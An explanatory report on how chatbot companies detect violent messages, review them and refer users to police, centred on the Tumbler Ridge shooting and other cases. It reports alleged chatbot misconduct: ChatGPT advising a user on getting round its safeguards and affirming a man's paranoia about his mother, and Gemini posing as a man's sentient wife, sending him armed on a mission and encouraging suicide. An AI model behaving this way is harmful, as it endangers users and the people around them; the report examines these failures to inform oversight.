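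Tripled odds make a large difference only when the risk is already substantial. If the same ratio held among ChatGPT users, which nobody has tested, a user with an 8% chance of planning violence without the sign would have about a 20% chance with it. A user with a one-in-a-million chance would have a three-in-a-million chance, which would justify very little. The study is also fairly weak evidence, because participants described their own past behaviour in a paid online survey. People who had become violent may have remembered their preparations better, or told the story in a way that made sense of what they did.

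A company can see only some of these signs. A chat may contain detailed questions about a person's movements that no friend ever hears, but the user has no reason to mention a shop purchase or a visit to the victim's street. Human witnesses also have a partial view. Meloy and O'Toole found that different people had often noticed different warnings, with relatives seeing a weapon at home while classmates heard the talk.

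Threat assessors also ask whether someone is moving towards an attack or away from it. Fein and colleagues suggest looking for thresholds the person has crossed, such as breaking a court order, making a will or expressing a willingness to die. Suicidal statements are therefore relevant to the safety of others. They also point to a serious danger to the writer, since 16 of Warren's 613 threateners killed themselves within the ten years, almost as many as committed a homicide.

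### How well people and software infer intent

Researchers have tested software on violent language more than on intent. In Moore's chat logs, the researchers confirmed 82 (62%) of the 133 messages that software had flagged as violent. That figure measures agreement about what the words expressed, not whether any of the writers meant to act.

Moore's software wrongly flagged 51 of 391,562 messages, or about one in 7,700. An average ChatGPT user sends roughly 22 messages a week. For the calculation's assumption of 0.1% to hold, software could wrongly flag no more than one message in 22,000, assuming mistakes are spread evenly across users. Moore's software made mistakes almost three times as often. The logs it processed were full of delusional talk, so it might do better on ordinary chats, and a company could tune its own software to be stricter about what it flags.

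Anthropic has warned that models can also err towards suspicion when they summarise conversations. If a human reviewer receives such a summary along with the flag, they may adopt the model's interpretation before reading what the user wrote. This is another way the two stages can lose their independence.

Untrained people more often err by dismissing a real threat. Meloy and O'Toole describe witnesses who heard about a planned attack and told themselves it was a joke, or that they were too busy to act. These accounts come only from cases that ended in violence, so they leave out everyone who correctly took a statement as a joke.

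Warren's team tested predictions against what happened later, but didn't use the wording of the threats to make them. Their statistical model used mental disorder, substance misuse, age at first conviction and, surprisingly, having no earlier convictions. It correctly identified 67% of those who became violent and 71% of those who didn't. Of its predictions of violence, 64% were right.

That success depended on a group in which violence was common. The model multiplies the odds of violence by about 2.3, so a person with a one-in-a-million chance would still have a chance of about 2.3 in a million. A tool that is useful to a court can therefore be nearly useless for screening every user of a chatbot.

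None of these studies tested whether a reader can tell from a chat which users will attack. Testing this would require conversations from people who later became violent, mixed with similar conversations from people who did not, and reviewers who didn't know the outcomes. Companies hold the conversations, while police and courts hold the records of violence. Warren's team joined court, psychiatric and police records without asking for consent, then permanently removed the names. Doing the same with chat logs could produce the evidence, but someone would have to match people's confessions to their police files before removing the names.

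## How do chatbot companies find and judge violent messages?

Chatbot companies use software to search conversations for signs of violence. Employees read some of what it finds and can dismiss a case, ban the user or refer the user to the police. OpenAI has described these steps in some detail and says it made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. It has not released figures showing how often its reviewers are right, and its rivals say less about how they decide.

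### From a flag to a decision

The main public account of the process is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026). OpenAI uses several kinds of software to check what users write and how they behave. Classifiers sort text into categories, such as threatening or harmless. Reasoning models, which work through a question in steps before answering, can consider a longer passage. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files, and blocklists contain items the company has already banned.

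Hash-matching and blocklists detect material that somebody has already identified. They are little help with a sentence like "I could kill him", so companies presumably rely mainly on classifiers and reasoning models for threats. A classifier typically scores each passage, and a person reviews those that score above a cut-off the company sets.

Trained reviewers then read the flagged passage along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says it uses people because software can pick up a worrying signal without fully capturing intent. The company limits what reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality.

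Reviewers have to decide whether the user has broken OpenAI's rules and whether the user may carry out an act of violence. The answers can differ. A man who wants help writing abusive messages to a neighbour is breaking the rules but may never physically hurt anyone. A user can also be dangerous without having broken any rule.

Reviewers can dismiss a case, give it low priority or pass it on for closer reading. If a user's offence merits a ban, OpenAI closes the account, bans the person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. Most enforcement ends there, and nobody outside the company hears about it.

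A small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a more thorough investigation. Investigators rate the overall risk against structured criteria, which OpenAI has not published, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

Suppose the software flags the woman who wished her brother-in-law dead. A reviewer who reads back and finds a long complaint about an inheritance would probably dismiss the case. If she had spent three weeks asking when he was home alone, and had mentioned buying a gun because of him, the same sentence ought to reach an investigator. Review can therefore correct some mistakes that come from reading a sentence in isolation, if reviewers have time to read the earlier messages.

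### What changed after June 2025

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user who eight months later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It did not tell the police at the time of the ban. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026, the company's vice president of global policy wrote that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026).

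OpenAI had loosened its criteria by the time O'Leary wrote. She dates the change to "several months ago", when the company consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Staff who see a risk of imminent violence can now refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today.

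The wording of the threshold for going to the police has shifted from planning to risk. Reviewers can point to signs of planning in a chat, such as a date or a list of names, but to assess risk they have to make a judgement about the person. Someone who writes every night that he has a gun and that his colleagues will be sorry has not set out a plan, but a reviewer might reasonably think him dangerous. His case could have ended with a ban under the old threshold, but could go to the police under the new one.

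The new criteria should reduce under-reading but will probably increase over-reading. In the earlier base-rate illustration, reviewers kept 1% of false alarms, and about 8% of the remaining users were planning violence. If looser criteria led reviewers to keep 2%, that share would fall to about 4%, and roughly 9,000 more harmless people a week would remain under suspicion. Flexible criteria are also harder to apply consistently, because two reviewers can agree on the facts in a chat but disagree about the risk.

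Staff can disagree even under a strict rule. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *美媒披露2.8万条对话* (2026), about a dozen employees debated whether to report the June 2025 account. Some wanted to tell Canadian police, but managers and lawyers judged the messages to be fantasy. Changing who makes the final decision may therefore matter more than changing the criteria.

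The danger must still be imminent. This is a serious limit, because mass shooters often plan for months, and a user in the second month of planning poses no imminent risk in the ordinary sense. If the user never mentions a date, the reviewer has to guess how close the attack is. OpenAI has told Canada that it will keep examining how it assesses imminence and credibility, but it has not explained how reviewers should make this guess.

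If "several months" is accurate, OpenAI probably adopted the flexible criteria before the shooting on 10 February 2026 but after it had closed the account and the case. O'Leary doesn't mention any search of older bans under the new criteria. Such a search might have found the account, but it would also have meant rereading the private conversations of many people who had done nothing violent since.

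Her statement that OpenAI would refer the account today is plausible but hard to test, because anyone who reads those chats today already knows what the user went on to do. A fairer test would mix this case with similar ones from users who never hurt anyone, and give them all to reviewers who didn't recognise it.

In the letter, OpenAI also promised to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, regularly reassess the cut-offs in its detection software, and better detect banned users who return. It had learned of the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public.

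### Why self-harm takes a different route

OpenAI treats a threat to someone else as a possible police matter and a threat to oneself mainly as a reason to offer support, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* described in autumn 2025. When users write that they want to hurt themselves, the model acknowledges their feelings and steers them towards help.

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not reporting self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. The following month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, described an exception for minors. OpenAI would contact the authorities if a teenager was suicidal, harm was imminent and it couldn't reach the parents.

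The division makes sense because the chatbot can respond to a suicidal user directly, by offering a helpline or encouraging a call to a friend. It can't reach the brother-in-law in the example, who doesn't know the conversation exists, so only the company, or somebody it tells, can warn him.

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal intent, far too many for the company to investigate each case the way it investigates a possible attack.

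For some users, OpenAI can contact a relative or friend instead of the police. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can't read the conversations, but if the software and trained reviewers detect possible acute distress, OpenAI may send the parents an alert containing only what they need to keep the teenager safe. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that adult users would soon be able to name a trusted contact who could receive such an alert.

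Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report that found ChatGPT's suicide-risk alerts to parents had not worked. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*.

Some users fit both categories, because a willingness to die can also signal danger to others. A user who writes "I'm ending it, and he's coming with me" needs a crisis line, and the other man may need protection. OpenAI's April account describes the routes for self-harm and for threats to others separately and gives no rule for a message that contains both. If software classed the message only as self-harm, the user might be shown a helpline number without any investigator seeing the threat.

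### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI disclosed its referral count on 30 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so nobody can tell whether the looser criteria increased referrals. OpenAI also didn't say how many conversations led to the referrals, which countries were involved, or how many referrals resulted in an arrest or a charge. The referrals may have included both threats to one person and planned mass attacks, but the total doesn't separate them.

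The total comes to about 15 referrals a week, or roughly one per quarter for every 4.5 million of the service's more than 900 million weekly users. In the base-rate illustration, nearly 10,000 users a week were still under suspicion after human review. Either the real software flags far fewer people than the illustration assumes, or reviewers and investigators clear almost everyone it flags.

A low number of referrals gives some protection against harmless messages being treated as threats on a large scale, but it is little evidence of how many real threats are missed. If 900 ChatGPT users were planning serious violence in a given week, as the illustration assumed, 200 referrals over three months could have reached less than a quarter of them, even if every referral was correct. The 900 is a guess, so this shows only that many cases could be missed when referrals are few.

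OpenAI received only 28 emergency requests for data from police in the first half of 2026, so it probably contacts police about dangerous users more often than they contact it. Over the same six months, it reported suspected child sexual exploitation at about 300 times the rate at which it later referred users to police over violence. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it, and software can recognise known images by their digital fingerprints, but it cannot identify a plan to kill someone this way.

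OpenAI says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". As evidence, it linked to news reports about one case in Brazil and one in Florida. In the Brazilian case, the information went from OpenAI to the FBI and then to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, according to a report that Rijo cites. A company would naturally choose examples that support its claim, and two cases out of more than 200 don't show how the rest turned out.

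OpenAI's first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, with updates every six months. OpenAI says it will explain how it trains its systems to detect and investigate violence, and will include anonymised examples and relevant data. But it hasn't committed to particular measures, such as referrals by country or the number of accounts banned. Rijo points out that a promise to share "meaningful findings" lets OpenAI decide which findings qualify.

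OpenAI says ChatGPT will respond more cautiously, and may end a chat, when it detects warning signs of violence, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the company doesn't define those signs. OpenAI says it is still working on how to recognise them reliably.

### Can reviewers keep up?

The careful reading in context that OpenAI describes requires enough people to do it. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, an investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports journalism, describes a tiny group that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. A woman called Sarah, who used to do this work, felt as though she read people's diaries for a living.

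In a hypothetical team of 20 reviewers, if each works 40 hours a week and spends five minutes on a case, the team can read 9,600 cases a week. If the software sends them 12,000 a week, the backlog grows by 2,400 a week and reaches 24,000 after ten weeks. A newly flagged conversation then waits two and a half weeks for a reader if the team takes cases in order. Reading the wider conversation properly might take half an hour per case, and the same team could then read only 1,600 cases a week.

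A company with a backlog can hire more reviewers, raise the software's cut-off for flagging conversations, or read the most urgent cases first. Raising the cut-off shortens the queue but leaves more conversations unread, some of which will contain real threats. Reading urgent cases first is sensible, but a person or software has to decide which ones are urgent. Software may put a methodical user at the back of the queue because he never uses violent language. Reviewers are supposed to catch this mistake, but they can't until they read the conversation.

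The investigation and OpenAI's claim about disrupted plots could both be accurate. A team might act quickly on the 15 clearest cases a week and still reach many others too late. The time between a flag and a decision would show how often this happens, but OpenAI hasn't published it. The contractors on Project Lily also read chats, but to improve the model, not to look for dangerous users.

### What other companies disclose

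Anthropic's process looks similar from the outside. According to an arrest report in a Florida case, its automated monitoring flagged messages about a shooting, a human team reviewed them because of their severity, and the company told the police. Brinsa (2026) describes that report in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* and complains that he can find no public account of any of these steps. Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do, but not who decides, how fast or at what threshold.

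In another case that Brinsa describes, a user typed a threat against Anthropic's chief executive on a Friday afternoon, and the company contacted the police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday. A spokesperson said the safeguards had worked as intended. Perhaps the software took days to flag the message, or perhaps a reviewer saw it within the hour and managers spent the weekend discussing it. These faults would need different remedies, but an outsider can't tell which one caused the delay.

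*AI Accomplices?*, by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, looks for this missing information in what Anthropic, Meta and Baidu, the Chinese company behind ERNIE Bot, disclose about how they handle violent content. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published it as Paper No. 367 on 23 November 2026. Asking the chatbot is no substitute for such disclosure, because a model can repeat its maker's public policy but has no access to the review queue. Claude "doesn't know either", as Brinsa puts it. It might correctly tell a user that it can't call the police, without telling her that an employee can.

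Aaronson and Moreno had already compared companies' statements with their chatbots' answers in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, which covered OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Their study examined users' rights and welfare, not police referrals. This method can expose a contradiction between a company's policy and its chatbot's answer, but a match between them doesn't prove that staff follow the policy.

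Among the other large companies, Meta has the closest thing to a referral policy in the rules for its social networks. Meta says it removes content, disables accounts and works with law enforcement when it believes there is a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. It also says it considers context to separate casual remarks from credible threats. But Meta developed these rules for posts that other people can see and report. Nobody else sees a private chat with Meta AI, so the company depends much more on its own software to detect threats.

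Google says it may give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes this can prevent a death or serious physical harm, and its examples include bomb threats and school shootings. That passage covers emergency requests from officials, so it doesn't specify when Google would report a Gemini user without being asked. In 2025, xAI's acceptable use policy for its chatbot, Grok, forbade promoting serious harm to human life. Such a ban doesn't specify whether anyone will read users' messages or whom the company might call.

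These differences in disclosure don't show which company handles threats best. A company could have a well-staffed team and say nothing about it, or describe its process well even though its staff are too busy to follow it.

### Which steps can outsiders check?

Outsiders can test how a chatbot replies. The *Online Harms AI Audit* put the same request to four chatbots in May and June 2026. Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version, and ChatGPT fell somewhere in between. Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it began. In longer conversations about the harms that Canada's online safety law addresses, chatbots produced harmful content or helped to produce it in roughly one in three attempts.

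Tests like this show only how the chatbot replies. Claude's refusal doesn't show whether Anthropic's software also flagged the conversation or whether anyone read it. A researcher could type a realistic threat and wait to see if the police came, but that would waste police time and might be a crime. If no police came, the software might have missed the message, or a reviewer might have correctly recognised it as a test.

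The table sets out what OpenAI has described and what an outsider would need in order to check it.

| Step | What OpenAI has described | What a check would require |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic flagging | The types of software | The number of flags, and a sample of conversations that the software passed over |
| Human review | What reviewers consider | The number of cases dismissed, and how long each one waited |
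| Closer investigation | That structured criteria exist | The criteria, and how often two investigators agree |
| Ban | That users can appeal | The number of bans for violence, and how many appeals succeed |
| Police referral | The total for one quarter | What the police found in each case |

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for keeping some of this secret, because a person planning an attack could use the exact criteria to avoid phrases that trigger a review. But this doesn't apply to most of the right-hand column. Knowing the average review time or the share of appeals that succeed wouldn't help anyone evade detection. Independent examiners could also study the criteria and a sample of cases in confidence, although this would expose more users' private conversations to strangers.

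Dismissed cases are the hardest to check, because when reviewers correctly decide that a furious message was just venting, the user never learns that anyone read it. Mistakes can become public. Police may visit a harmless person the company reported, who can then complain to a journalist, and the public may find out after an attack that the company had dismissed a dangerous person.

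## Which warnings were missed?

OpenAI staff read messages from the future Tumbler Ridge attacker eight months before she killed eight people, and the company decided not to tell the police. This is the clearest missed warning in any chatbot case so far. In the cases of a shooting at Florida State University, a murder-suicide in Connecticut and the death behind the lawsuit *Gavalas v. Google*, nobody has shown that a reviewer saw the conversations in time. The complaints in those three cases are largely about the chatbots' replies.

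### Tumbler Ridge, from the ban to the apology

In June 2025, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, spent several days describing gun violence to ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI confirms that its software detected the account, people then reviewed it, and the company closed it for breaking the rules.

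What happened between the flag and the ban is less certain. O'Leary's letter to the Canadian government mentions a human review but no disagreement. The Wall Street Journal reported a staff debate in which some employees saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to call the police. One complaint from the victims' families goes further, alleging that a safety team urged management to notify the authorities and that the company's leaders chose to deactivate the account instead (Michigan Public, 2026). Settling a split among staff is a judgement call, but managers would need a much better reason to overrule a team of specialists who agreed.

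The attacker went on using ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI admits it found only after the attack. The plaintiffs count this as a separate failure. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was ‘obsessed’ with guns* reports that OpenAI had banned both accounts, which doesn't match what the company says.

US prosecutors allege that by August 2025 she was telling another person what she intended to do. Holliday's *'I shot them'* (2026) describes an FBI complaint that quotes her messages on Discord, a chat service, saying she wants to commit the deadliest mass shooting in Canadian history. The recipient, a resident of Washington state, is charged with conspiracy to murder people in a foreign country. Defence lawyers argue that the messages show their client never wanted anyone to die, according to Associated Press' *Texts show U.S. resident charged in Canada school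 shooting isn't a danger* (2026). The Canadian Press' *A timeline before and after mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, B.C* (2026) reports from a defence motion that the two sent almost 74,000 texts between 1 August and the day of the attack, which is about 380 a day.

On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. About 25 other people were injured. After learning of the attack, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force that also polices the town. Discord, too, reported the messages to the authorities only after the attack.

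The public first learned of the June ban about ten days after the shooting, from Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) and other news reports. In April, Sam Altman wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted police to the banned account. Nobody had disputed that OpenAI made no report, and Altman did not say that one would have saved anyone.

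Families filed seven lawsuits in California that month, and survivors filed 30 more in early September, according to The New York Times (2026). British Columbia's government sued later in September. Its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chats with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

### More than 1,800 refusals

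Much of the dispute is now about ChatGPT's replies. In court papers unsealed on 7 December 2026, OpenAI says ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The company accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively.

Mother Jones had described a much more compliant chatbot in two articles that autumn, in which ChatGPT advised her on getting round its safeguards and praised a piece of gun equipment she had made. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the November article relied on unnamed sources and the September one did not describe its sources. The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT produced violent sexual fantasies for a user who had said she was a minor with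 mental health problems.

These accounts are compatible, because a chatbot can refuse 1,800 requests and still give a harmful answer to the next one, especially when the user keeps rewording the question. Judging the figure requires knowing how many violent requests ChatGPT answered and what it told her.

The refusals are also awkward for OpenAI because the model repeatedly treated this user's requests as unacceptable, about five times a day if she made them over a year. If OpenAI had sent accounts with a long run of refusals back to a human reviewer, staff might have found the second account before the attack. How much this would have helped depends on how many of the refusals came after the June ban and how many harmless users are refused as often.

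The plaintiffs claim that an update in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to get. OpenAI replies that the attacker received several safety messages in a row, wrote that she disliked the new version, and said she would switch to other AI tools. The company says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If so, the stricter model limited what she could get from ChatGPT but also led her to use it far less. This fits the finding by Cheng and colleagues that people are less inclined to return to a chatbot that has criticised them. The drop in use may help OpenAI's defence, but it may not have made anyone in Tumbler Ridge safer, since a company can't see what a user types into a rival's product.

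Outsiders should soon be able to check some of this. On 3 December, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the chats be released on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited the police investigation as one reason to keep the chats secret, but that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked the court to seal anything.

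### What could the police have done?

If OpenAI had called the RCMP in June 2025, local officers would have recognised her name. Police had gone to the family home several times over several years because of concerns about her mental health, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). They had apprehended her more than once for assessment under the province's Mental Health Act, and she sometimes went to hospital. They had also seized guns from the home a couple of years before the attack, then returned them after a successful court petition.

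The best reason to think a referral might have mattered is that the police knew about the hospital visits and the guns but had not seen the violent messages. OpenAI had the messages but probably didn't know about the rest. A violent chat is much stronger evidence when it comes from a teenager whom officers have already taken for psychiatric assessment and whose home has had guns in it.

Officers would also have had legal powers to act under section 117.04 of Canada's Criminal Code, which lets police seize firearms, in some cases without a warrant, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a person's access to them is a safety risk. A judge reviews the seizure and can ban the person from possessing weapons for up to five years. Since 2023, anyone, including a relative, has been able to ask a court for an emergency order that removes a person's guns for up to 30 days. The court can also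 order people who live with that person to store their own guns elsewhere.

Nobody outside the investigation knows whether a seizure would have taken the guns used in the shootings. The RCMP's commander in British Columbia said in February that police had never seized either the shotgun believed to have killed the two victims at home or the main gun from the school. The origin of the school gun was unknown. If she got it after June 2025, a search that summer would have missed it. In September 2026, the RCMP commissioner was still withholding details about the firearms because the investigation was active (Bronskill, 2026, *RCMP boss Duheme says it’s still too soon to release details*).

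Seized guns can also be returned, as had already happened in this house. CKPGToday's *A warning unheeded* (2026) quotes Chad Zummack, a retired RCMP firearms specialist, who says that police mistakes over a 30-day legal deadline could have led to guns being returned when they shouldn't have been. In a 2023 report, he had warned about gaps in officers' training. A defence lawyer, however, told Global News that people very rarely get seized guns back, especially in cases involving young people.

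For a referral to prevent the attack by this route, police had to follow it up, find enough grounds to act, remove the guns she would otherwise have used, and keep her from getting others until February. If each step had a 70% chance of success, which is only a guess, the chance of all four would be about 24%. Even that chance of preventing eight deaths would have been well worth a phone call. The police visit might also have prevented the attack in another way, for example by alerting her mother or leading to another psychiatric assessment.

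A referral in June may have come too early to be useful. The messages that OpenAI read then described violent scenes, and the company says it found no imminent plan. If an officer had visited, the teenager might have said it was all made up, and the officer might have had no evidence to the contrary. The Discord messages that prosecutors quote begin in August and are far more explicit. A report in the autumn, based on those messages or on the second account, would have given police more evidence.

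By then other people and companies had seen warnings too. She had allegedly used the gaming platform Roblox to simulate a mass shooting in a shopping mall. The accused in Washington state allegedly knew of her plans for at least six months and told no one in authority. This is a typical case of leakage, and such silence is also common, as Schildkraut and colleagues found. ChatGPT was one of several places where somebody could have raised the alarm, and others may have had better evidence.

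The head of the FBI's Seattle office said officials did not know whether the shooter would have gone through with the attack without the accused's loyalty and willingness to livestream it (Bellisle, 2026, *Washington resident conspired with Canadian school shooter before attack, officials say*).

No official review has yet published an answer. In March, the province's chief coroner ordered an inquest, a public inquiry in which a jury of five to seven people can recommend ways to prevent similar deaths. BC Coroners Service's *Chief coroner’s statement on Tumbler Ridge* (2026) says the date will follow once the investigation is finished. *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge* (Depner, 2026) says the inquest will examine how the mental health and public safety systems work together and how the attacker got her guns. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders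 inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* says the inquest will also look at the part AI played.

The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating, but OpenAI has gone to court to challenge an order to produce documents. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports that, in the California lawsuits, OpenAI argues that much of the evidence about what caused the attack is in British Columbia, with police, mental health providers and schools. OpenAI has an interest in saying this because it wants the cases moved to Canada, but it is probably right, since its own records can show what staff knew in June 2025 but not what a constable would have done with the information.

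### Florida State, Connecticut and Gavalas

In the other three cases, it is much less clear that there was a warning for a reviewer to act on. The table compares them with Tumbler Ridge. Most of the failures in the last column are allegations that no court has tested.

| Case | Violent intent in the chats | Flag before the violence | Alleged failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | Scenes of gun violence | Yes, in June 2025 | Judgement; later, detection of the second account; also replies |
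| Florida State | Questions, but no plain threat made public | None known | Detection and replies |
| Connecticut | None in the published chats | None known | Replies |
| *Gavalas v. Google* | Yes, but the family says Gemini prompted it | None that led anyone to step in, the family says | Replies and detection |

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged a student, and his conversations with ChatGPT became evidence. He had asked about guns, about earlier shootings and about how the country would react to one at his university. OpenAI says that ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could have found elsewhere and did not encourage violence. The company identified his account after the attack and gave the information to the police. A year later, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation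 into OpenAI.

If the public messages are typical, this was mainly a detection problem. Each question could have come from a student writing an essay, so software that judges messages one at a time would have been unlikely to flag any of them. The questions look alarming only when read together, and only if the reader gives weight to his asking about his own campus. A human reviewer might have noticed this, but there is no public sign that software ever sent the conversation to one.

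In Connecticut in August 2025, a 56-year-old man killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself. He had posted videos of his chats with ChatGPT, in which the chatbot agreed that people were watching him and encouraged his suspicions about his mother. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025. The chats he published contain no discussion of killing her or himself. The estate said at the time that OpenAI had not handed over the full chat history, so the unpublished chats may include a threat.

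On the published evidence, a search for violent statements would have found nothing in this case. A search for delusions might have found him, along with hundreds of thousands of other users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. Very few of them are dangerous, and no police force could visit them all. The alleged failure is therefore sycophancy, because the realistic chance to help was in the conversation, where ChatGPT could have questioned his idea that his mother was plotting against him.

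*Gavalas v. Google* concerns a 36-year-old Florida man who died by suicide in October 2025. His father, who sued in March 2026, alleges that Gemini presented itself as his son's sentient wife, drew him into imaginary missions, and sent him armed to a place near Miami's airport to stage a violent incident. The expected target never appeared and nobody was hurt. The father alleges that Gemini later encouraged his son to die so that he and the chatbot could be together, and that no safeguard ever brought in a human. Google says that Gemini told the man it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times.

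If the allegations are true, the chatbot raised the violent idea before the user did, the reverse of the usual order. A company that searches only what users type could miss such a case, so it would need to check its model's replies as well. Google's defence resembles OpenAI's, which cited 500 suggestions of help. A crisis line number is of limited use if the same chatbot returns to the fantasy in its next message. Only the full conversation can show whether Gemini did this.

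### Judging with the ending known

All four cases became public because somebody died. Journalists and lawyers read the conversations knowing about the death, so a message that might have passed for dark fiction looks like a warning. Nobody publishes the chats of people who wrote similar things in June 2025 when no death followed.

Knowing the outcome changes people's judgement even when they try to ignore it. Susan and Gary LaBine tested this in *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias* (1996), in which participants read about a therapist treating a possibly dangerous patient. Participants who learned that the patient had become violent were more likely to call the therapist negligent than those who learned that he had not, although the therapist had acted the same way in both cases. Jurors in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits would also know the outcome, as does anyone who reads the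 released chats.

However, hindsight is a weaker excuse for OpenAI than for most companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees wanted to call the police in June 2025, before any of them knew what would happen. The danger was therefore visible enough for people who did this work to argue about it.

But the same employees may have argued for a report in many other cases where no violence followed. If they urged managers to call the police about five accounts that year and one of those users went on to kill people, their judgment was excellent and the managers should have listened. If they urged it about 5,000 accounts, they were right about this one mostly because they were worried about so many. OpenAI's records should show roughly how many accounts staff wanted to report, and the lawsuits could force the company to produce them.

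## What happened when companies called the police?

The public has learned details of at least five reports that chatbot companies made in 2026 about violent messages. Police arrested three of the five users, and one of them has pleaded guilty. Nobody has shown that any of the five would have attacked someone if the company had not reported them, although one had already been harassing the woman he wrote about.

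| Case | What the user wrote | Evidence outside the chat | Speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Palm Beach, Florida (OpenAI) | He would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month | Texts he had sent her | Arrest about six days after the FBI passed on the chats | Guilty plea, eight years' probation |
| Espírito Santo, Brazil (OpenAI) | He would kill his son, attack others and then kill himself | Unidentified substances and a knotted rope | Arrest three days after state police received the file | Still under investigation in September |
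| San Francisco (Anthropic) | He had bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target | None reported | Report four days after the message | Account banned; no arrest or charge by 4 September |
| Bonita Springs, Florida (Anthropic) | She would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and had a new gun | None reported | Arrest within about four days of the first message | Felony charge |
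| Namyangju, South Korea (Anthropic) | He would blow up Anthropic's headquarters | A search found nothing dangerous | Search eight days after the message | Case closed |

These cases are a poor guide to referrals in general. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September, but its two cases in the table are not among them because police had arrested both men before July. Those two cases are probably the Florida and Brazilian ones that OpenAI cited as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. Reporters also tend to find such cases through arrest reports and court files, so they may find no trace of a visit in which an officer talks briefly to a harmless user and leaves.

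### Two cases with evidence outside the chat

The West Palm Beach user was a 25-year-old financial analyst at a large bank. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) gives a detailed account based on the Palm Beach Post and the arrest warrant. His girlfriend broke up with him in March 2026, by phone because she feared how he would react in person. She tried to block him, but he kept calling and texting from temporary numbers.

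He also confided in ChatGPT, at first about the relationship, but over about two months his messages turned into a plan to kill her and then himself, with a place and a deadline. He threatened her family too, and told ChatGPT that she didn't know about the threats. El Imparcial's *Hombre de Florida usó ChatGPT para describir cómo asesinaría a su exnovia* (2026) reports that he wrote that he was tracking her schedule.

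OpenAI reported the conversations to the FBI, which passed them to the Palm Beach County sheriff. Detectives compared the chats with screenshots of texts he had sent his former girlfriend. They found the same pattern of behaviour in both, concluded that the threat was credible and arrested him on 29 May.

The detectives could therefore confirm one of the more serious warning signs, that he was pursuing the victim. Another sign may have been false. He told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns and had sent her photos of guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). A defence lawyer has an obvious interest in saying this, but prosecutors would probably have been less willing to accept probation if the police had found the guns. People can invent even concrete details in a private chat, and a reviewer who sees only the chat can't check them.

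The reports also leave unclear how close his deadline was, which makes a large difference to how dangerous he looks. According to 박, he talked in March of killing her by the end of the month. If so, the deadline had passed about two months before the arrest, and he had not attacked her. If he repeated the threat in May, detectives reached him two days before the new deadline.

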